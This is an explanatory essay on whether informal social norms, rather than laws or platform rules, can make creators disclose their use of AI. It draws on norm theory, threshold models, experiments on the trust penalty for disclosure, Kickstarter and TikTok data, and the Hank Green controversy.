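# Can informal social norms enforce disclosure of AI-generated content?

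## What a disclosure norm is, and what it would take to enforce one

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, and people use them for everything from fixing grammar to producing whole books. The audience often cannot tell. Disclosure is a creator's own statement, visible to the audience, that they used AI and roughly how. Some governments have begun to require it. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required anyone who publishes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest, to tell people so. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* list both duties. Novels, blog posts, job applications and fan fiction mostly fall outside such laws. For these, the main pressure to disclose AI use comes from what other people will think and do, and whether that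 is enough remains an open question.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) point out in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that acknowledging human collaborators is a long-standing norm, even in informal settings where no written rule requires it. Disclosing AI help has not become as common. They cite Draxler and colleagues, who found that writers are less likely to acknowledge a contribution from AI than one from a person. The result is hidden AI use, meaning AI use that the audience would expect to be told about but isn't.

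### From a generated image to an edited paragraph

The difficulty in deciding what counts as AI-generated lies mostly between clear cases, such as an image made from a one-line request, which is AI-generated, and a paragraph its author ran through a spelling checker, which is not. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts text into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement (the AI takes over the higher-level organisation of the language) and fully AI-generated (the model gets only a topic and determines both content and wording). In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), Xexéo presents a longer scale, from fully human-authored text to generation over many steps, but he doubts that any single scale is enough. An AI can write a passage that a human then reviews thoroughly, and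 a chatbot can supply the central idea of a passage without writing any of its sentences.

Companies that need a workable rule draw one line and accept some odd results. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for its self-publishing service count a text as AI-generated if a tool created the actual content, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the text and used AI only to refine it or to brainstorm, it is AI-assisted and the author need not disclose it. So a novelist who rewrites nearly every sentence of a machine draft has to disclose it, while one who has a machine polish nearly every sentence of her own draft does not, even though the two finished books could look much alike.

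*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) measures how much AI changes a human draft using an edit ratio, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the AI-edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. The researchers generated 279,000 edited texts, using 31 prompts for jobs that ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail. They found a consistent measurable style in text that AI wrote from scratch but not in text that it edited. Readers can't calculate the edit ratio themselves because they don't have the original draft.

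EU drafters also had to deal with this boundary. An early version of the EU's voluntary labelling code separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the second draft removed that taxonomy completely, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026). The Commission presented this as simplification. The optional icons that came with the final code keep a cruder distinction. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, a report from a civil-society project, describes one icon for fully generated content, one for partly modified content and a basic one for general use.

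A disclosure is usually short, such as a sentence in the acknowledgements, a tag on a story or a label on a picture, and how much it tells the audience varies. Xexéo describes the sentence "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" as "often true but weak", since the AI might have shaped the argument or only checked the grammar. He prefers guidance from the engineering society IEEE, under which authors name the system, the sections it affected and the level of use. Amazon's rule requires authors to inform Amazon, which does not by itself inform readers.

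### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a definition precise enough to test in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R for situations of type S in a population P. R is a social norm if a sufficiently large part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on condition that:

- enough people in P follow R (she calls this belief an empirical expectation), and
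- enough people in P expect them to follow R (a normative expectation). For some people this works only if the others might also punish a breach or reward compliance.

People prefer to follow a social norm on the condition that others follow it and think they should, which distinguishes it from a habit, a convention, a moral rule or a law. A historian who writes down every source because she would otherwise lose track has a habit, and she would keep it even if nobody else did the same. She follows a convention when she puts the date in brackets after the author's name, because she wants to match her colleagues, gains nothing by deviating, and would switch if they did. If she thinks that passing off another person's words is theft, she follows a moral rule and gives credit even when everyone around her plagiarises. Where the law requires credit, a court can enforce it whatever her colleagues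 think. She follows a social norm if she credits sources because her colleagues do and think she should, is sometimes tempted not to, and would become less careful if she learned that they had.

The same practice can be a moral rule for one person and a social norm for another. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri suggests telling the two apart by asking people what they would do if most of those who matter to them behaved differently. A writer who would keep labelling her AI use after every other writer had stopped is following a moral rule, so nobody needs to enforce it on her.

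Her definition also allows a norm to exist while nobody follows it. Every author in a genre might be willing to disclose if the others did, but stay silent because they see no labels. This problem is probably easier to fix than authors thinking they have nothing to disclose, because a change in what people expect of each other could be enough.

Bicchieri explains the temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose Ann and Ben have both used AI in novels they sell to the same readers. If both disclose it, readers can trust what authors tell them. If only Ann hides it, she sells her book as written without AI, which puts Ben at a disadvantage. If both hide it, readers learn to trust neither of them. The payoffs and the ranking below are Bicchieri's, but the novelists are added here as an illustration.

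| Ann | Ben | Ann's material payoff | Ann's ranking if she follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| discloses | discloses | 3 | best |
| hides | discloses | 4 | third |
| hides | hides | 1 | second |
| discloses | hides | 0 | worst |

On material payoffs alone, Ann should hide, since she gets 4 rather than 3 if Ben discloses and 1 rather than 0 if he hides. If she is disposed to follow the norm, her best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. If we score her outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, and she thinks Ben will disclose with probability *q*, her expected score is 3*q* from disclosing and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from hiding, so she discloses when *q* is above one half. Different scores would move the threshold but not remove it. Even an author disposed to follow the norm therefore hides once she believes that enough others do. Bicchieri notes that in repeated laboratory games of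 this kind, cooperation starts high and drops steeply after the first defections.

The people whose behaviour counts differ from group to group, and Bicchieri calls them the reference network. Programmers seem to differ greatly from novelists here. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), a study of code review in which 97.8% of participants generated code with AI, detected no disclosure penalty, meaning no loss of trust or value for admitting AI use. The paper suggests that reviewers who use the tools daily don't see using them as deviant. The wording of the disclosure may also have helped, because it named the human as author and the AI as a tool, so somebody remained accountable.

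Elsewhere, expectations about disclosure seem only partly formed. *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (Boles, 2026) describes how Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB sets out a box at conferences and invites passers-by to confess their AI use anonymously. One card reads "I wrote a book using AI and didn't disclose it". Bicchieri treats guilt as a sign that people accept the expectation they have violated, so cards like this one hint that some creators think their readers were entitled to know. But because Newman asked for secrets, the cards can't show how common this guilt is. Newman concludes that "People don't know what the rules are".

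### Who does the enforcing

Informal enforcement is pressure from peers, audiences or business partners, in the form of criticism, lost reputation or a refusal to do business. It has no fixed procedure and no appeal. Private bodies with written rules can have both. Amazon, for example, checks books with software and human reviewers, rejects or removes those that break its guidelines, tells the author and hears appeals. Public authorities, chiefly national market regulators and the European Commission's AI Office, enforce the EU's labelling duties.

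Actual cases mix the three. Amazon promises to investigate any book reported for a possible breach, so a suspicious reader can trigger a company investigation. CADE reports that EU law exempts AI text from labelling if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, which leaves disclosure in much of publishing to editors and their readers. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta had to respond to allegations that AI had written a prize-winning story by Jamir Nazir, who denies it. In that case, outside pressure fell on a gatekeeper, a body that controls access to an audience.

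A publisher that drops an author because readers are angry, with no written AI rule to point to, is enforcing a norm informally by refusing to do business. If the same publisher invokes an AI clause in the contract, it is applying a formal rule. The important question for a disclosure norm is how much enforcement would remain without such clauses, platform policies and laws.

### Four conditions

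For informal enforcement to carry most of the load, four things would have to be true:

1. People agree on what creators must disclose.
2. Disclosing costs a creator less than hiding.
3. Someone notices when creators hide AI use.
4. Audiences punish creators who hide it and spare those who disclose it.

Agreement matters because people can evade a vague norm without openly breaking it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving people who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They avoided situations in which the norm of reciprocity applied, without rejecting the norm itself. A writer who describes a generated draft as "assisted" does something similar. Honest disagreement about when to disclose has the same effect. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) found that freelance workers often mistook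 signals in job descriptions for clients' tacit approval of AI use, and Fang and colleagues found that readers consider disclosure more necessary than writers do.

A creator deciding whether to disclose AI use weighs a fairly certain loss now against a larger one that may never come. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can unravel when buyers cannot judge quality. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies his argument to research, concluding that voluntary disclosure "does not converge on a workable standard". If readers mark down admitted AI use and cannot detect hidden use, honest authors are penalized and others are not, so the honest ones have a reason to stop disclosing. The argument depends on both conditions, and the first seems not to hold among the programmers discussed above, so disclosure there may hold up without anyone policing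 it.

Undisclosed use is hard to notice because people use AI in private. Bicchieri observes that norms about private behaviour can keep their public support while many people quietly break them. She suggests that such norms may last longer than others for this reason, then decay quickly once people learn how common the cheating is. If she is right, a burst of exposures could weaken a disclosure norm by showing people how rarely others comply. People can also be caught without detection software. The New York Times found invented or wrongly attributed quotations in a book on AI and truth, and Boles recounts that the book's writer then admitted AI had helped him with it.

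To enforce disclosure, punishment has to fall on people who hide their AI use rather than on those who disclose it. Many journals forbid peer reviewers to use AI at all, so reviewers who have used it cannot say so without admitting a breach, and those who haven't cannot prove it. Such a rule punishes honesty and teaches people to keep quiet. An audience that treats an AI label as an admission of laziness has the same effect, even without a rule.

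Noticing and punishing violations is necessary only for creators who don't accept the disclosure norm as reasonable. Bicchieri lists three reasons for obeying a norm: fear of punishment, a wish to please, and acceptance that others' expectations are reasonable. Only acceptance works when nobody is watching, and she thinks a norm survives in that situation only if acceptance motivates a critical number of people.

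### How to tell whether it works

The most direct measure of compliance is the share of AI-made work whose creators disclose it. That share depends heavily on which uses of AI the norm covers, even if creators behave the same way. For example, a site might have 1,000 stories, of which AI drafted 100 and polished another 300, with labels on only 80 of the drafted ones. If the norm covers any AI use, the disclosed share is 80 out of 400, or 20%. If it follows Amazon's line and covers only the drafted stories, the share is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

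Labels are easy to count, but the total amount of AI-generated content has to be estimated with detectors or anonymous surveys. Detector-based estimates should be most reliable for text that AI wrote outright, because AI editing leaves no consistent trace. A high share of labeled content would not by itself show that social pressure produced it, because many sites also have written rules that encourage disclosure. Comparing settings with strong formal rules to settings with almost none would help separate the two effects.

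The other measure is the number of people falsely accused, meaning those accused of hiding AI use who did not use AI in the way alleged. A community could probably raise its disclosure share by accusing everybody, but this would harm the people who wrote every word themselves. Andrew Deck, who covers AI for Nieman Journalism Lab, already sees audiences assuming that real media is AI-generated. False accusations are harder to count than labels. Neither Nazir's denial nor the accusers' suspicion settles whether the accusation was false, so any tally needs a separate category for cases that nobody can resolve.

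## Do people agree on when AI use must be disclosed?

People can enforce a disclosure rule only if enough of them share it, and at present they share it only in part. Readers want disclosure more often than writers think it necessary. Even fans of the same creator can disagree about uses that leave no visible trace in the finished work, such as research. Sociologists have several models of how a group comes to share a rule, and these help show which disagreements would keep a norm from forming.

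### Why people start to want a norm

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman traced the demand for norms to side effects. People harmed by someone else's act gain an interest in controlling it. Sometimes they can bargain. A man kept awake by his neighbour's piano can offer her something in return for quiet after ten. But when an act harms many people slightly, none of them has enough at stake to strike such a deal, and the group can't easily bargain as one. People then begin to demand a norm, which gives them a recognised say over what the other person does.

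Hidden AI use fits this account fairly well. Someone who buys a novel believing that a person wrote it loses a little if a machine did, and thousands of readers can't each negotiate with the author. Other authors lose too, because a reader who has been misled by one such book trusts all of them less. A publisher needs a norm less, since it can set terms in its contract with the author.

People can want a norm and still not get one, because somebody has to reward those who comply or punish those who don't, and everyone affected would rather leave that to others. Coleman also thought it mattered who benefits. He called a norm conjoint if it benefits the same people it binds, and disjoint if it benefits one group and binds another. Citation among historians is conjoint, because every historian gives credit and wants to receive it. A norm against smoking in a shared office is disjoint, because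 non-smokers want it and smokers have to obey it. A norm of disclosing AI use is closer to disjoint for novelists, and closer to conjoint on a fan fiction site where most readers also write.

### How many people it takes

A group may never arrive at a norm even if everyone in it would accept it. Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in, because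 everyone else would need at least two others to riot first.

Let F(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. Once *n* people have acted, F(*n*) people are willing to act, and the process stops when F(*n*) = *n*. In the original crowd F(*n*) is always *n* + 1, so the riot grows until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd F(1) = 1, so it stops after one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but someone who saw only the outcomes would think that one was full of rioters and the other full of peaceful citizens.

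Authors who disclose only if enough others do are in the same position. Ann, the novelist in the earlier example, discloses when she thinks the chance that Ben will is above one half. Other authors would have other thresholds, and an author who treats disclosure as a moral rule has a threshold of zero. Suppose that in a genre of 100 authors, three disclose regardless of what others do. The other 97 would all disclose if twenty authors did, but none of them would if ten or fewer did. Only the three will disclose, and a critic who counted the labels would wrongly conclude that the other authors don't care about disclosure.

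Authors also know less about their peers' behavior than rioters do. Everyone in the square can see who is rioting and who isn't, but an author who says nothing may have hidden AI use or used none. Suppose 10 of 100 new novels carry a label. If ten authors used AI, all of them disclosed it, but if fifty did, only one in five disclosed. An author who is willing to disclose once half of her AI-using colleagues do would disclose in the first case but not the second. She sees ten labels either way, so she has to guess how much AI use is hidden.

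A committed minority can sometimes get a group past this kind of obstacle. Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Science, 2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name. The confederates' share of the group ranged from about 15% to about 35%. Most of a group switched to the new name only when confederates made up at least a quarter of it.

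This is encouraging for disclosure because the quarter is a share of the people who deal with one another, which in a forum of forty writers means ten. But names are a convention in Bicchieri's sense, so nobody gains by using the wrong one, whereas an author who hides AI use while others disclose does gain. Players in the naming game also saw what their partner had chosen after every round, while authors see only the labels. The confederates worked for the researchers and lost nothing by holding out. Real committed disclosers would lose some trust and perhaps some sales while waiting for the others, so the minority would probably have to be larger or more stubborn. A committed minority who think disclosure is pointless could also tip a group the other way.

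### Readers and writers

Fang and colleagues measured how many people see disclosure as a duty. In August 2025 they recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants for research, and analysed answers from 727 of them. Each participant read one short scenario. Chance decided whether they imagined reading the text or writing it, and whether it was a school application statement, a cover letter, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog post. No rule in the scenarios forbade AI. The scenarios also varied how the writer had used it, with each of four factors set to high or low:

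- replaceability, or whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI
- effort, or how much time and work the writer put in
- intentionality, or whether the writer had a concrete plan and steered the AI towards it
- directness, or how much of the AI's text went into the final version with few changes.

Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

The odds that a writer said disclosure was necessary were 79.7% lower than the odds for a reader. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if 75% of readers said yes (odds of 3 to 1), about 38% of writers would. This gap applies when all four factors are low, and it changes a great deal with how deliberately the writer steered the AI. The table uses the published coefficients to vary that factor while keeping the other three low. Each number is the odds of a yes relative to the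 odds for readers of a text whose writer let the AI lead.

| | Writer let the AI lead | Writer steered the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants imagining they were readers | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Participants imagining they were writers | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When the writer had a plan and steered the AI towards it, readers and writers nearly agreed. When the writer let the AI take over, readers became much more likely to want disclosure, while writers became slightly less likely to think it necessary. Most of the disagreement is therefore about AI-led writing, which is also where readers most want disclosure. Perhaps writers who ask an AI for something specific remember doing so, while those who follow its suggestions don't feel there is anything to report. Fang and colleagues suggest two broader explanations. Writers may underrate what the AI did because people tend to credit themselves for good outcomes,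 and they may barely notice the AI because it is now so built into writing software.

The odds that a participant considered disclosure necessary were also about two and a half times higher when the writer pasted in the AI's text with few changes. Effort and the purpose of the text made no detectable difference, so participants held a travel blogger to much the same standard as a job applicant. Fang and colleagues also report that people thought disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have managed without AI. That result is shaky because the paper's definition of replaceability and its list of scenario wordings use "high" and "low" for opposite cases.

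The gap between readers and writers is an obstacle because only writers can disclose. In Coleman's terms the norm is disjoint, meaning that it benefits one group and binds another. A writer who assumes readers expect what she would expect of herself will underestimate their expectations. She is also the only person who knows whether she steered the AI or let it lead. Since nobody watches her write, compliance depends largely on whether she accepts the norm herself, and in this study acceptance was weakest among writers.

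There is some hope of narrowing the gap between readers and writers. The study assigned these roles at random, so both groups were the same kind of people, and a writer might be persuaded to look at her text as a reader would. Participants who placed more value on honesty about AI were much more likely to call disclosure necessary. Fang and colleagues propose that platforms show a short reminder of that value to writers who seem to have let the AI lead. But the participants were only imagining these situations. Fang and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in practice, since people imagining themselves as writers may have called disclosure necessary in order to look honest.

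A survey from August 2026 points in the same direction. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports that about half of adults would publish such work without saying so, although they believe that other people should disclose it. TechRadar tagged the article "Use.AI", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a business of that name produced and paid for the survey. Surveys that companies release for publicity are weak evidence, so the figure of one half is a rough indication. Some respondents may simply want an exemption for themselves. Others may be like Ann, willing to disclose if they thought others would. Bicchieri's question, about what people would do if others behaved differently, would separate the two groups.

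Audiences are not unanimous either. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked people how they would feel if they found out AI had been involved in seven kinds of work, including a speech, a song, a painting and a news article. Reactions leaned negative for all seven, but many people expressed no opinion either way. People without an opinion are unlikely to punish an author for not disclosing AI use.

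### The dispute over Hank Green

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how widely people can disagree about AI use that adds nothing to the final text. Hank Green, who makes science and education videos, has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels. At the end of July, he used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. Chatbots often write this when a user corrects them, and some viewers concluded that he was reading a generated script. Green denied it. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his explanation that he had made the remark off the cuff but had used ChatGPT to research the video. He then apologised at length on Reddit, wrote that he had relied "too heavily on AI as a research aid", and said he would make videos more slowly.

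Green had done nothing that needed disclosing by his own standard. He had told Digiday that any words ChatGPT wrote in a script would be "a failure of the policy", and using AI to find papers doesn't add words to a script. Some of his audience had a different standard. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) attributes the clash partly to the way Green presents himself and partly to fans who ascribed their own values to him. In Bicchieri's terms, Green misjudged what his audience expected, and they misunderstood what he had agreed to.

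The audience was divided too. Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, found many supportive comments. Of the negative ones, some were furious, but more were ambivalent. One commenter argued that, whether or not AI has valid uses, the community the Green brothers had built over 20 years would never accept it. Green wrote that he and his readers very likely disagreed about how, or even whether, people should use AI, and that this disagreement made sense. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes a climate in which people judge a creator who thinks a problem through with a chatbot as harshly as one who generates the whole work.

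Much of the anger was about using AI at all, and only some of it was about Green not disclosing it. The two are hard to separate, because people who object to a use will feel they should have been told about it, while those who consider it harmless rarely mind. This makes it difficult for people to agree on disclosure before they agree on which uses are acceptable.

Hank Green's fellow science communicators don't agree on when AI use must be disclosed. Randolph interviewed several of them for *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*, an article in Scientific American. The molecular biologist Raven Baxter uses AI for coding and for understanding what interests her audience, but prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her field. Joe Hanson, who hosts a science programme on PBS, has used AI to get through complex material, which is close to what Green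 did. All the interviewees were warier of letting AI write for the public than of using it behind the scenes. Hanson doubts that there is a universal rule. He thinks communicators should be open with their own audiences and go by how they react.

Some creators try to settle the matter by writing their own rules. After the dispute, the Vox journalist Marina Bolotnikova argued on WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy* that people need a personal AI policy. In *My Personal AI Policy*, last updated in November 2026, the web developer Josh Comeau states that he wrote every word on his blog and doesn't use AI for outlines, ideas or feedback. He admits to one generated preview image, for a post about AI, and uses AI tools for code. He is much stricter about writing than Green was. UTS (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, quotes standards for videos that exclude generated images and music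 and bar creators from trusting a chatbot's output as a source. Taken literally, the rule about sources would still let creators use a chatbot to find papers, so it doesn't settle Green's case.

A published policy saves readers from guessing and gives them a definite standard to hold the creator to. But if every creator writes a different policy, readers have to check each one before they know whether anyone has broken it. A reader who punishes a violation then enforces only that creator's own rule, not a shared norm.

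### Do the disagreements follow a pattern?

People's views on when AI use must be disclosed could differ at random, or they could follow shared considerations. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 20 people who use Mastodon or Bluesky, two social networks that spread control over many users, developers and moderators. On Mastodon, each independently run server sets its own rules. News coverage often calls these networks anti-AI, and users reacted badly when Bluesky's developers released an AI tool called Attie in 2026. It soon became the second most blocked account on the site.

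Between June and August 2026, the researchers asked participants about seven uses of AI, including turning bullet points into a post, making an image to go with a post, correcting a post's grammar, shortening it to fit the character limit and summarising a feed. Few answers were a simple yes or no to AI. People set boundaries that depended on the technology itself, how it entered their shared space and what someone used it for. How much each of these mattered varied from person to person, and for the same person from one use to the next.

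The interviews covered whether AI use is appropriate, not whether creators must disclose it, and 20 volunteers can't represent two networks. Still, the interviews suggest that people who disagree about a case may be weighing the same things differently, so they can at least argue with one another. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* recommends that communities define their boundaries before making decisions.

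*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a smaller study, describes interviews with two creators and four viewers. One creator, who makes finance posts for Instagram, used AI to extend magazine images to fit the page. The creator considered this a minor adjustment, didn't disclose it, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. After discussing how people could misuse such edits, the creator reconsidered whether routine ones should be exempt from disclosure. This is a single case, but the creator's view shifted after one conversation, without any threat of punishment.

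### Will people stop expecting disclosure?

People generally don't disclose using a spellchecker, and if AI becomes as ordinary, the expectation of disclosure might disappear before people agree on its terms. Some participants in the study by Fang and colleagues already reasoned this way. One called disclosure unnecessary because using AI "is a common practice", and another because almost everyone has used it. The programmers described earlier, nearly all of whom generated code with AI, didn't seem to think less of colleagues who admitted doing so.

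This view has a sound argument behind it, since a label is useful when it tells readers something they wouldn't have assumed. If 2 novels in 100 involved AI, a label would identify a rare case. If 98 did, readers who assumed AI use would almost always be right, and the useful statement would be that an author used none, as Comeau says of his writing. On Coleman's account, demand for the disclosure norm should then weaken too, because readers who expect AI use aren't misled when an author doesn't mention it.

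The reply is that readers have always wanted to know more than whether AI was used. In the experiment, answers differed greatly depending on whether the writer had steered the AI and how much of its text remained. A reader may assume that software has corrected the grammar of every history article, which doesn't affect what the article argues, and still want to know if AI chose the argument. On this view the norm would narrow, and people would stop expecting disclosure of corrections and perhaps of literature searches, but would still expect it for work in which the AI took the lead.

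Both outcomes would start with a fall in the number of labels, but readers' expectations would distinguish them. If readers stop caring, the norm no longer serves a purpose and its decline does little harm. If readers still want to know, but writers stop telling them because they see so few others doing so, the norm has failed in the way Granovetter's model allows, with a group settling on behaviour that many of its members don't want. A narrower norm would also be harder to enforce, because authors would have to describe how they worked instead of just adding a "made with AI" tag, and readers can't check that description from the finished text.

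## What creators lose by disclosing, and when hiding pays

Writers who accept that readers want to know about AI use still have a reason to hide it, because they usually lose something by admitting it. An informal norm has to outweigh this disclosure penalty. If readers mark down an openly AI-assisted book by a few per cent, mild disapproval of hiding might be enough. If they mark it down by a third, an author will probably disclose only if she expects someone to catch her. Researchers have measured the penalty in online experiments and on real platforms, and found losses from zero to about 40%.

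### How much disclosure costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

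Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when the person admitted it. This additional loss, the exposure penalty, is the main way an informal norm can deter creators from hiding their AI use.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, reported in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half of them learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. The other half saw a spinning loading icon and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen person who saw the disclosure would trust him less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63 times in 100. With so few participants,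 the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger, but a second run of the experiment produced the same pattern.

Readers of fiction and poetry react in the same direction, though less strongly. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT had produced the writing, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written it. In the first experiment, they randomly told readers that a poem came from ChatGPT or from "a poet", and readers rated it from 1 to 7 for quality, creativity and enjoyment. The gap between the two groups' ratings is therefore what an author gains by successfully hiding AI use. It averaged 6.2% across all the experiments, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The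 researchers could not reliably shrink the gap by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human or describing the work as a collaboration.

Raters in an experiment have nothing at stake, so data from real platforms are a useful check. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts, published before and after the platform began to require AI labels. Labelled posts got 7 to 8% fewer likes, as Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports, and comments and shares together fell by about 7%. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a similar effect in advertising. In its field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, disclosing that computer-generated characters promoting products were AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched a video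 for three seconds.

The largest loss appeared where people had to pay in advance. Since August 2023, Kickstarter, where the public funds projects before they exist, has required creators to state specifically how they use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) searched 35,832 Kickstarter projects for keywords that indicate AI use, then compared the change in those projects' funding after the policy with the change for all the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all projects equally. Before the policy, AI projects raised about a quarter more money than similar projects without AI, and afterwards about a quarter less. Relative to the other projects, their funds fell by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

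The two groups followed parallel trends in the year before the policy, which supports the comparison. But the figures would look similar if the public had turned against AI after August 2023. The estimate may also be too low for creators who complied. Only about 6% of projects carried an AI disclosure after the policy, while the keyword search marked about 15% of the whole sample as AI-related, so the average probably includes many projects that never disclosed.

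### What the penalty depends on

Schilke and Reimann think that disclosing AI use makes people notice a departure from the usual way of doing the work. In their account, observers first find the behaviour untypical, then question the person's commitment and sincerity, and end up trusting them less. To see what people object to, the researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six questioned whether this was appropriate, writing that she was "outsourcing her job" or taking the easy route.

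If this account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because people would no longer take the first step of noticing something unusual. That fits the lack of a detectable penalty among the programmers described earlier, but it fits less well with the finding that frequent AI users in the 13 experiments still lost trust. The order of the steps is also uncertain, because the researchers measured these impressions but did not vary them separately.

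Perceived effort seems to matter most for creative work. In the TikTok research, people thought creators of labelled posts had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. Carney and colleagues conclude that viewers were reacting to a weaker one-sided bond with the creator, not to poor quality or to AI in general. The loss disappeared when the AI tool looked complicated to use. In two of the creative-writing experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that the penalty vanished, and even became a small advantage for AI, once they accounted for how much effort readers thought had gone into a story.

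If audiences penalise creators for doing less of the work, a creator who worked hard and explains how should lose less. This was roughly true on Kickstarter, where creators lost less if their disclosures were detailed and sounded personal and honest, and more if AI had produced most of the project. Cheerful disclosures also did worse. In follow-up experiments with Americans recruited online, Wang and Liang used ChatGPT to rewrite real disclosures, varying one quality at a time. Very positive wording made participants suspect the creator was exaggerating what the AI could do, and they then rated the creator as less competent and were less willing to pledge.

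Evidence from news is thinner. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that only some disclosures lowered trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports both positive and negative effects of disclosure in advertising. It also notes that the main studies of disclosure and trust drew on people in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, so creators elsewhere may face a different penalty.

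Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that authorship labels had no detectable effect on how far messages changed people's minds, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they meant to share them. In the experiment, 1,601 people read messages about public policies with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. The messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels had no detectable effect even though 94.6% of those who saw one believed it.

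These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A policy argument can convince people who don't care who wrote it, but trust and loyalty depend on how readers see the author. In a single experiment by Rae, described in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not it carried an AI label, but they considered the labelled creators less qualified and thought they had made less effort. So a campaigner trying to change minds about a tax may lose almost nothing by labelling her leaflet, while a novelist has more to lose because she depends on readers who like her and will buy her next book.

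### Why silence is not a confession

If audiences treated silence as an admission, creators would gain nothing by hiding. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that this can happen without any rule or punishment. Suppose five novelists used AI for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their text, readers prefer less AI, and each novelist can prove her figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 50%, so the novelists at 0% and 25% gain by disclosing. The remaining three average 75%, so the one at 50% discloses, and then the one at 75% does too. Only the novelist at 100% stays silent, and readers can infer from her silence that her novel is fully generated. Economists call this process unravelling.

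Unravelling depends on authors being able to prove what they say. An author who used no AI can say so, but so can an author who used AI for everything, and readers usually can't tell them apart. Unravelling starts with the author who has the best news to disclose, so it never begins if she can't prove it.

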